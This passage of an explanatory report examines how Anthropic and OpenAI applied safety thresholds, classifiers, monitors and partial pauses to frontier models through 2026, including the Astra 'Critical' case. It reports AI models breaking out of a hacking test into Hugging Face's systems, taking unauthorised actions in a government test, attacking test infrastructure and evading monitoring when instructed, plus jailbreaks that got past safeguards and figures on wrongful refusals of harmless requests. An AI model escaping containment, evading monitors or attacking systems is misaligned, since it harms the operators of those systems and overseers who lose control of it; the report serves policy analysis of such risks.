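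The main new safeguard was a set of constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers as they appear, and block dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden uses and has an AI generate examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Making such a weapon involves many steps that often go wrong, so Anthropic aimed to block long sequences of help rather than single facts, such as the formula for sarin. Organisations it had vetted could get exemptions.

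Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Two people had to authorise any access to them, for instance, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes an hour. A thief would need 100 hours to copy them, which would give defenders about four days to notice.

Anthropic had put most of this response in writing beforehand. The ASL-3 standard dated from October 2024, when Anthropic also published non-binding plans for four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers, later checks on conversations, and quick fixes when someone got past the safeguards. All four were in place seven months later. Because Anthropic had begun preparing after its previous model, it could launch Opus 4 with the safeguards on. It also said it might switch them off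 if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

About a week before the launch, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. The timing suggests that Anthropic doubted it could meet the earlier version. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written as news of the activation broke, pointed out that safety plans like Anthropic's were voluntary and that the US had no binding rules for frontier AI.

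### How the classifiers became cheap

Classifiers cost money to run, and they sometimes block harmless questions. The first prototype was too expensive and blocked too many harmless questions, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for the next two versions.

| Version | Extra computing | Harmless requests refused | Resistance to attack |
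|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% more than before | Attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |

Out of 100,000 harmless requests, the older version would wrongly refuse about 380 and the newer one about 50. The February 2025 figures come from a research system, and Opus 4 may have done better. Anthropic described the extra computing for Opus 4 as "moderate" and said it had reduced false refusals since the research phase. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the older system's costs had limited how widely Anthropic could deploy it. They measured the new system's 0.05% refusal rate by running the system alongside real traffic without letting it block anything.

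Most of the saving in compute came from checking conversations in two stages. In an intermediate design, a small classifier screened every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a larger one that used three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, the two together use an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The final design replaced the small classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it is a simple calculation on signals the main model already produces.

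A refusal also disrupted the customer's work less than it might have. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised developers to retry blocked requests automatically on Sonnet 4, an older model.

### High in biology

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. But it reasoned that recent models had each improved a little, and that a series of small improvements could take a model past the High threshold even if none of them looked important. In August it took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model.

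The Preparedness Framework had listed suitable safeguards three months before the first designation, without specifying which to use. OpenAI trained the model to refuse detailed help with dangerous biology. It also built a two-tier monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model determines which answers the user may see. Staff could ban users who kept asking for help with weapons and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

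On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of the items it flagged were acceptable. That share would be different in ordinary traffic, but OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes block safe uses. It planned a trusted access programme to give vetted customers, such as biodefence researchers, detailed answers that other users would not get.

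Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on most dangerous questions. OpenAI fixed all seven. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a review from the AI Lab Watch blog, was more critical. It judged the misuse safeguards moderately robust but found OpenAI's account of its security so vague that outsiders could not tell whether the company claimed to meet its own standard. The review also asked why OpenAI had not applied the High designation sooner. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 was below High. ChatGPT agent scored no higher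 than earlier models on a similar virology test. OpenAI may therefore have introduced the new safeguards when they were ready, some months after a model first needed them.

### High in cybersecurity

OpenAI gave more notice in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it said it expected models to reach High "in the near future", and on 5 February 2026 it applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. The previous version scored 87% on the consistency test, which OpenAI judged not consistent enough, and the new one scored 90%. If High had required a halt, a gain of about three points would have helped to stop a major product.

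The restrictions that followed were much milder. Paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately, but OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets customers run a model automatically and at scale (Goldman, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also sent some risky requests to a weaker model. People who often used advanced hacking functions had to prove their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the checks might affect legitimate security workers while the company adjusted them. The checks probably did affect these workers, because on a hard set of examples about three quarters of the answers the monitor flagged were outside the categories it was meant to catch.

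The monitor was also fairly easy to bypass. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours of manual work. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the forbidden requests in a test set. OpenAI concluded that the testers' six jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release, since it had other safeguards and would fix the weaknesses.

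The sharpest dispute was over the protection against a model's own misbehaviour that the framework requires before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped it and had therefore broken California's law on frontier AI. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. A lawyer at Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the text did not look ambiguous.

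OpenAI's own account weakens its case. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It monitored internal use only after the event, and it accepted that such monitoring would not protect adequately against the risks of internal deployment. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were still questioning whether OpenAI had put the safeguard in place.

### The same ability on other ladders

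Google's lower steps have led to fewer publicly visible changes. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the CCL, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. It released both models. Google's staff decide what goes into the response plan, so outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the plan was adequate.

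*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's High cyber threshold with Google's and found that they describe roughly the same harm in different ways. OpenAI's threshold is based on what the model can do, while Google's is based on how much expected harm it would add. Expected harm also depends on who gets access, so a capable model that only a few vetted firms can use might count as High at OpenAI and stay below Google's threshold.

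Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber risk. Version 2.2 named the risk but said the threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic restricts hacking requests on its strongest public models, although no level in the policy requires it to.

### A report in place of a verdict

AI R&D-4, Anthropic's threshold for a model that could fully do an entry-level researcher's job, is hard to test because of the word "fully". A model might write experiments faster than any junior employee and still fail to notice that a result makes no sense, so an exam score can't show whether it could do the whole job.

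Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty before it judged, in February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine how a model might undermine its developer's work and what would stop it. "More capable than Opus 4.5" is much easier to judge than "equivalent to a junior researcher", so the promise gave Anthropic an earlier and clearer trigger for a similar response.

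Anthropic had to do little more to meet AI R&D-4, because it already had the required security and the sabotage report supplied most of the written case. But Anthropic published the report on 10 February, after Opus 4.6 had come out, so outside readers could not use it to argue against the release.

### Claude Fable 5 and a more expensive step

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and significantly help somebody developing a weapon. Because the company could not yet reliably separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. People asking about a blood test were sent to the weaker model along with people asking about viruses.

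On 7 August a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. Health questions and classroom biology mostly went through again, but virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research. Holding the model back until the classifier improved would have delayed its release by weeks or months.

Anthropic preferred the block because delaying the model would have cost far more. For example, if biology brings in 3% of a model's revenue, losing all of it for eight weeks costs about a quarter of one week's total revenue. Delaying the model for eight weeks costs eight weeks' total revenue, about 33 times as much.

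The share of requests affected can be a poor guide to a restriction's consequences, though. Anthropic also had Fable 5 give weakened answers to people building advanced AI systems, without telling them, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that within hours researchers were accusing the company of sabotage. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Some critics objected to the secrecy, and others to Anthropic keeping for itself a research tool that it denied to everyone else. A hidden restriction also fails the first test of a working ladder, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone has applied it.

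### Cheap and useful, or merely cheap?

| Model and level | Response in writing beforehand? | Main price | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Yes | Extra computing, some false refusals | Safeguards on at launch |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Yes, with a choice of measures | Some safe biology blocked | Safeguards on at launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Yes, but one requirement in dispute | Identity checks, diverted requests | Full API access delayed |
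| Claude Opus 4.6, AI R&D-4 hard to rule out | Yes | One report | Report followed the release |
| Claude Fable 5, biology | In general terms | Almost all biology for two months | Block used instead of a longer delay |

On a favourable reading, the lower levels worked because they were affordable. Companies could apply them while still in doubt, as a mild first step is meant to allow. Anthropic later supported a long laboratory trial to resolve its doubts about biology, but the results were ambiguous, and Anthropic noted that stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that waited for proof would have acted far too late. The measures, including the classifiers, also got cheaper with practice, and Anthropic might never have invested in the classifiers without a rule that required it to.

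It would be too harsh to say that these steps held in biology because they inconvenienced nobody. The classifiers stopped most attacks, and Anthropic stopped offering a whole subject on its best public model for two months. The criticism fits cybersecurity better. OpenAI did what its framework listed, but a government team got past the monitor in about ten hours, and most customers could use the model from the first day.

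The cases also do not show that either company would accept a step that slowed its own research. Nearly all the restrictions applied to customers. The exception was the safeguard for OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply and kept using the model.

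## What happened when a model reached the level whose written response was a halt?

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its research after finding that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI continued the rest of the work and released the model less than four weeks later.

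The case is hard to interpret because OpenAI was still repairing its security after an earlier incident when the Astra results came in. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI announced the Astra finding on 7 August, the day after reaching it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, based on several days of internal tests and the views of experts. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet a new set of security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model worked as an agent, including in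 training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

On 18 August OpenAI gave more details, saying it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Astra training and tests that already met the requirements continued. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

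The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to other defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Latent Space reported that the general release was also gradual, starting with a limited set of organisations and reaching paying ChatGPT users and API customers over several days.

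OpenAI could have avoided the label for longer by arguing that a browser and an operating system were not the "many" hardened systems that Critical requires. Instead, it went public after only a few days of testing, before it could have known how long the delay would last. But by 1 September the label had become much easier to accept, because the safeguards were ready.

### Which event caused which pause

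In its September account, OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the break-in. It had stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, to strengthen the systems in which it trains models. Some press reports attributed the pause to the Astra finding instead. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning in response to that finding.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar order of events. Strict controls on training and testing followed the break-in, and OpenAI strengthened them soon afterwards when Astra looked as if it might be Critical.

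| Step | Main reason in OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Break-in |
| Holding back the largest run until 28 August | Higher standards for training, after both events |
| Pausing Astra work that failed the new requirements | Possible Critical level |
| Monitoring all Astra activity that used tools | Possible Critical level |
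| Limiting access to the strongest cyber functions at release | Confirmed Critical level |

The division isn't exact. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Better isolation would have helped with both problems, and Astra might have needed a longer pause if OpenAI had not already started improving isolation in July.

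Still, OpenAI's broadest pause in training was a response to an accident, and no level in its framework has an accident as its trigger. OpenAI had not placed the models behind the break-in at Critical. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that staff had underestimated the model that escaped and so left it unmonitored. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it was then using for customers, but not for all of its own research, would have prevented the break-in.

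Anthropic also paused, although it had dropped its general halt clause in February. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. So two companies, one with a halt clause and one without, interrupted training after their models attacked real systems. An embarrassing accident may be a stronger trigger than a written threshold. Both companies were also under pressure from their staff, since more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

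### What the partial pause cost

OpenAI said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. The Next Web called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to the monitored work. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing and the monitored work used 30, the monitoring would need another 6. The true share could be higher or lower, because OpenAI did not say how much of its work it monitored and the computing needed for monitoring varied between tasks.

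Lost time probably mattered more. OpenAI said that raising its security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, but OpenAI had not announced a release date before then, so outsiders can't tell how late it was. Some of the testing would have happened anyway.

Forlini reported that other research and work on customer products continued, so the company could take August's measures without stopping its main activity. A complete halt of uncertain length would have been much harder to withstand, particularly with a rival ready to take customers.

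Some burdens continued after the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitors can also interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

The new monitoring has a small halt rule of its own, which OpenAI specified more clearly than the large one. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. If the alert is top-priority and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Nolan describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves it to staff. Even so, stopping one run is a small enough loss that an employee could plausibly do it on a false alarm.

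### Did OpenAI follow the halt clause?

On a lenient reading, OpenAI followed its framework, because the halt ends once the company has specified Critical-standard safeguards. On 7 August it could already tell which Astra work met its new requirements, so it must have had some version of those safeguards. Only work that met the requirements could continue. Axios similarly described the slowdown as something the framework required until the right safeguards were in place.

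On an even more lenient reading, the halt would have begun only when OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical, on 1 September. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient the same day, so the halt would have ended as soon as it began. By then there was also little left to halt in that version of the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that day that Astra's training was complete, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*.

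OpenAI's practice makes this second argument hard to accept. It had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and its legal framework gives such decisions as an example of leaving a safety margin when OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. By the same approach, it should have treated Astra as Critical from 7 August. The Preparedness Framework also requires additional safeguards during development for models that are only forecast to reach Critical.

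On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped development altogether until it had met the whole Critical standard, which has to cover misuse and the model's own misbehaviour as well as security requirements for training. In mid-August some Astra training continued while OpenAI was still gathering evidence on alignment and moving workloads to safer systems. Forlini's account is closer to this reading, describing the framework as a commitment to pause development at Critical so that the company had time to work out further safeguards.

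In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, US Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the promise to "halt further development" and called on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. That was more than either reading would support. Even under a strict reading of OpenAI's clause, work could resume once the company had a Critical standard and met it.

### Was there a standard before work continued?

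OpenAI published two descriptions of its new requirements before the large run restarted. The first, on 7 August, listed kinds of control without stating how strong each had to be. The second, on 18 August, was more detailed and included one aim that a tester could check: a break-in to a single workload should not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" without setting a threshold.

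On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards for a model like Astra had to robustly prevent attackers from using it against hardened systems, and had to detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. By then, the large run for future versions of Astra had been going for four days.

OpenAI had not published a complete Critical standard before work continued. That does not prove a breach, because the clause requires the company to specify a standard but does not mention publishing it. OpenAI says it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and its internal documents may be much more exact. Because outsiders could not see whether a standard existed, a breach was much harder to spot than the clause's wording suggested.

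OpenAI probably stayed within the wording of its rule, if those internal requirements covered misuse and misalignment as well as security, but it did not do what most people would expect from the word "halt". It more clearly failed by not updating the framework before Astra reached Critical, though it had expected to do so before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI then had 16 months to do so before the first warning about Astra.

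### Were the safeguards sufficient?

The framework also requires sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. OpenAI's evidence shows a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, and Sol refused 59%. These rates cover only the models' own refusals, before any other safeguard is applied.

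OpenAI also built a test based on the July break-in. The test gave models an extremely hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that most resembled the original one, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

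Worse, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to. Many of the August measures relied on monitoring. Transformer, a publication about AI, called the combination of findings a recipe for a model that is "very hard to monitor or control". OpenAI had already answered this sort of criticism by treating alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. That order is sensible, but it makes the limits of the alignment tests more important.

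These figures don't settle whether the safeguards were sufficient, because the framework sets no required level. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), made the general complaint in its title almost a year earlier. OpenAI did add substantial protections for Astra, but it chose them itself.

### How outsiders judged the pause

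OpenAI had delayed or withheld finished models before, including the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 for seven months, but it had never paused training over safety, according to the newsletter post *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the new pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She thinks the length of a delay matters less than whether a developer takes enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or under compulsion.

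Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported Toner's comments, also quoted Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. Freedman thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. But he said how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

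Mowshowitz approved of locking down Astra and was glad that OpenAI was deliberately slowing development, but he noted that the company had no interest in an extended pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

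Toner was mostly considering whether OpenAI had used the time well, while Adler wanted to know whether anybody could rely on a developer to do it again. OpenAI's conduct in August comes close to passing the first test and failing the second.

### Partial steps in place of a halt

Research on regulators suggests that an agency with only a drastic sanction will seldom use it. OpenAI got around this problem by acknowledging that it might have reached the trigger, then dividing the response so that some work paused and the rest continued. That is more open than denying that the model was dangerous, and it probably made the early warning on 7 August easier to give.

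Whether the smaller measures were an adequate substitute for a complete halt depends on how well the new controls worked. Suppose OpenAI had ten Astra projects, each carrying 10 units of risk under the old security. Six meet the new requirements and continue, and the other four stop. If the controls remove 80% of the risk from each continuing project, the total falls from 100 units to 12, and 60% of the work goes on. A complete halt would remove the last 12 units but stop all the work. If the controls remove only 20%, 48 units remain, and a complete halt would prevent almost twice as much harm as the partial one. Only OpenAI could estimate how much risk the controls removed.

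The Astra case alone can't show that drastic clauses turn into moderate steps when a model reaches them. OpenAI was already rebuilding its security after the break-in, with politicians, journalists and its own employees watching. Without those pressures, the same finding might have led to a shorter pause, or to no announcement at all. A Critical finding in biology might have led to a longer pause, since the controls that isolate a hacking model from the internet would do little about a customer who wants help with a virus. The clause may also have contributed to the pause by giving staff who wanted to slow down a written reason to do so, even if it did not produce a complete stop.

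The case shows that a company can reach a level marked "halt" without everyone agreeing on whether a halt is due, when it starts or what would end it. OpenAI settled these questions in the weeks when delay was most damaging to it. If it had written the August measures into the framework a year earlier, with a test for restarting the large run, outsiders could have checked its conduct against them.

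OpenAI may still do so for the next model. On 18 August it said that its revised framework would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, with outside organisations taking part. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that had mostly been hypothetical when it first imagined them. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July. In any new version, OpenAI will have to address the clause that Astra tested, either by writing the missing Critical standard or by replacing the halt with something it is more willing to carry out.

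## Could AI levels be given smaller steps?

A developer can gradually tighten at least four measures before it stops work altogether. It can restrict who uses a model, monitor more of what the model does, keep a new model out of its own research for a while, or make the next training run smaller or later. A government could require any of these. Many written company policies already provide for halts. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR catalogue of twelve company policies, nine of which set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

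| Measure | Mild setting | Severe setting | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weaker answers on a few topics | A handful of vetted organisations | Theft of the weights; risks inside the company |
| Monitoring | Checking a sample of conversations afterwards | Checking every action before it takes effect | Attacks the monitor can't recognise |
| Wait before research use | 14 days | Nine months | Research with older models |
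| Next training run | A delay of a few weeks | No larger run until safeguards improve | Models that already exist |

Anterola and colleagues offer a way to compare settings for the first two measures. They estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They then multiply the result by an exposure factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API, less than 1 for one with restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for one with open weights, because users can copy it and strip out its safeguards.

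Suppose a hacking model on general sale would lead to 1,000 extra attacks a year, of which 2% succeed at a cost of $5 million each. The expected harm is $100 million. Restricting the model to vetted customers, with an exposure factor of 0.1, reduces that to $10 million. Monitoring that stops half of the successful attacks reduces it to $50 million alone, or $5 million with the restriction. A developer could also choose intermediate steps by vetting more customers or fewer. But Anterola and colleagues describe their exposure factors as illustrative assumptions, and these have the weakest evidence in the risk model, so anyone designing a ladder of access steps would need better numbers.

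### A limited release that no level required

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. Its policy had no cyber threshold to require this restriction. Anthropic was still testing its models' hacking abilities, but had not committed to what it would do with the results.

The restriction was a large step for a company that sells access to its models, but Anthropic could bear it because it could go on selling the others. It was also easy to adjust, since a developer can admit more organisations a few at a time or stop admitting them. But it was weak as a step in a graduated system, because nobody could have predicted it from the policy, and if Anthropic had released the model to the public, nobody could have pointed to a cyber level that it had ignored.

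### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several more intermediate measures on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

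Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment than were then in place, and it used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. The delay resembles a halt clause with a short first term, except that Anthropic itself decides when security and alignment are good enough.

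Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the full passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he adds that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, or about 15% of a nine-month lead over a Chinese developer.

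The six-week delay has much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so a later training run can use any discoveries made in that time.

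The 14-day wait looks more effective in the same model, provided the developer maintains it as AI takes over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI automates nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
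|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

These estimates are very uncertain, and their rough agreement is weak confirmation because they all come from one model. The pattern is still useful because the delay grows roughly in proportion to the wait, so a regulator could adjust the delay gradually by changing the wait. In Gould and Bostock's figures, a wait 4.3 times as long produces a delay 3.4 times as long. The total delay is longer than one wait because a developer repeats the wait for each new AI model. But it isn't enormous, because researchers can carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

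Gaining much time would require a long wait, though. Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. At the rate Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, gaining one year would require a wait of about 174 days for every model, or more if longer waits continue to gain less time per day. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting AI research to models trained at least nine months earlier.

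The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks steps like Anthropic's are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to about 85 when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is persuasive if developers will get no warning before a disaster. If testers can spot trouble in a new model before it helps to build the next one, even a short wait has some value, but 14 days may be too few. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that some problems are hard to find in a short test, such as those that emerge when many AI agents work together or during long tasks.

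Amodei rejects a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable", but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. The trigger for that halt is a change of belief, which no outsider could observe.

### Limits that move as safeguards improve

OpenAI proposed a different kind of small step on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Jakub Pachocki had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

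Testers calculate perplexity from the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gave the correct words in a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a perplexity that a developer's models must not go below until its safeguards are ready.

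Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss describes only the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to do things like write code and solve science problems. Loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A developer that had reached a limit could stop pretraining and spend the spare computing power on reinforcement learning, which would make its models better at hacking without changing their official score.

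The proposal amounts to a series of small conditional halts, and a developer whose oversight kept up would never have to stop. It gives developers a better way to get past a halt than OpenAI's current halt clause does, because each limit would come with a milestone for passing it. How disruptive it would be depends on how far apart the limits are and how hard the milestones are to meet.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. The third could also be limited directly. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research to a rule that blocks models at capability thresholds. A cap can start at any level and tighten gradually, without anyone having to prove that a particular model is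 dangerous.

But someone has to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) looks for a definition that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their work. Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing to improve capabilities, and a cap cuts that to 30%. If it can pass off 20 points of this work as product development, it has to cut only the other 40 points to 30, and the real share falls only to 50%. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest safe definition would count everything a company does, but that would also restrict its safety research.

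### A ladder for governments, and a government without one

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of publishing concrete proposals for a "regulatory ladder", government policies that become stricter as risk grows. It did not describe the steps at the time. Amodei's November essay suggests what some of them might be. It calls for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole.

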